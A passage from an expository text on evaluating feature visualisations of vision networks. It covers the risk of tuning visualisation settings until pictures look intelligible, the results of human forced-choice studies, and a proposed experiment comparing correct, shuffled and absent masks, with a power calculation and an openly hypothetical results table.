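Ratings and recognisability are also weak evidence for another reason: researchers often develop visualisation methods with these qualities in mind. An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems distinguishes two levels of adjustment. The optimiser adjusts an image until it excites the unit. Researchers then adjust the optimiser's penalties and other settings, and keep the changes that make the pictures easier to understand.

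The essay compares this process to exploratory data analysis in psychology. Trying many analyses is a legitimate way to find hypotheses, but the analysis that happens to give a striking result is not a test of them. Similarly, an intelligible picture is weak evidence that the unit responds to something intelligible, because the researchers would have discarded a procedure that produced unintelligible pictures. The essay argues that the pictures are still valuable because they show the most intelligible part of what a unit does, though this may be only a small part.

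How easy a channel looks to interpret can depend heavily on settings such as when the optimisation stops. In Borowski and colleagues' study, the synthesised images excited the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs, the images had little contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features.

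They also checked whether researchers mislead readers by publishing only the clearest units. Accuracy was slightly higher for nine hand-picked channels than for randomly chosen ones. The difference was not significant for either type of reference image, although there was a small effect when the two types were analysed together (p = 0.035). Hand-picking units therefore seems to matter little in this task. The comparison does not test the effect of tuning the procedure, because the tuning was the same for both sets of channels.

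Masks add more settings to tune, including the crops, the number of steps and the threshold for full opacity. Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations, and each has a 10 per cent chance of marking something recognisable for reasons unrelated to the unit. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one combination does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A figure that shows only the best of the 20 would look convincing even if the masks contained no information about the unit.

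One remedy is to fix the procedure in advance. The researcher tunes the settings on one set of units, writes them down, then applies them to a new random set and reports every result. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly set their rules for excluding participants before collecting data. For their online repeat of the earlier comparison between synthesised images and photographs, they first calculated that 130 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Participants scored 65 per cent with synthesised images and 84 per cent with photographs.

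The default settings of most visualisation tools come from years of making pictures clearer, so keeping the settings fixed does not undo that tuning. Scoring people's predictions addresses this problem directly, because an attractive picture scores no better in a forced-choice test unless it helps people choose correctly.

### A study that isolates the mask

MACO's study compared a mask with no mask. To learn whether the position of the highlighting matters, one also needs a mask that hides equally much but marks the wrong part. The following design is a proposal:

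1. Choose 60 neurons at random from several layers, and synthesise four images for each with settings fixed beforehand.
2. Compute a mask for every image. Keep the fifth of the pixels with the highest values visible and turn the rest grey.
3. For the shuffled condition, give each image the mask of a different neuron from the same layer.
4. Collect photographs that excite each neuron, and make two copies of each with different patches covered. Both patches should cover parts of the main object, and their effects on the neuron should differ clearly.
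5. Show the questions without visualisations to a separate group, and drop those that most people answer correctly.
6. Give each participant 20 neurons with the correct mask, 20 with a shuffled mask and 20 with no mask. Rotate the conditions so that every neuron appears equally often in each.

The study uses single neurons because images for whole channels fill with copies of the pattern, and class outputs are too easy to name. Swapping masks between neurons is better than shifting them at random because it preserves any general tendency to mark the middle of the image. If every mask marks the same central patch, the correct and shuffled conditions will look alike, as they should.

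The important comparison is between the correct and shuffled masks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the 5 per cent level, the number of independent answers needed per condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For accuracies of 67 and 62 per cent, this gives about 1,430 answers, which 72 participants could provide. The real study would need more people because answers from the same person or about the same neuron are not fully independent. Simulations with pilot data could be used to estimate how many.

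The pattern across all three conditions helps to explain the result. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Correct mask | Shuffled mask | No mask | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 62% | 67% | The mask draws attention to a part people would otherwise overlook |
| 67% | 62% | 67% | The mask marks a useful part, but people find it without help |
| 72% | 72% | 67% | Hiding most of the image helps, wherever the visible part is |
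| 62% | 62% | 67% | Both masks hide context that people need |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | People ignore the masks, or the images do not help with these questions |

Without a shuffled mask, the second and last rows would look the same, so MACO's study could not have distinguished them, even with many more participants.

A second set of questions could replace the photographs with new images synthesised for the same neurons from other random starts. If the correct mask helps with these images but not with photographs, it probably marks something real in the visualisation that does not carry over to natural images. Adding a condition that uses masks from an edge detector would show whether people benefit from information about the network or merely from seeing the most vivid part of the picture.

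Participants should also rate their confidence after each answer, as they did in the studies by Borowski and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues. If shuffled masks make participants less accurate but no less confident, they trust the highlighting even when it is wrong.
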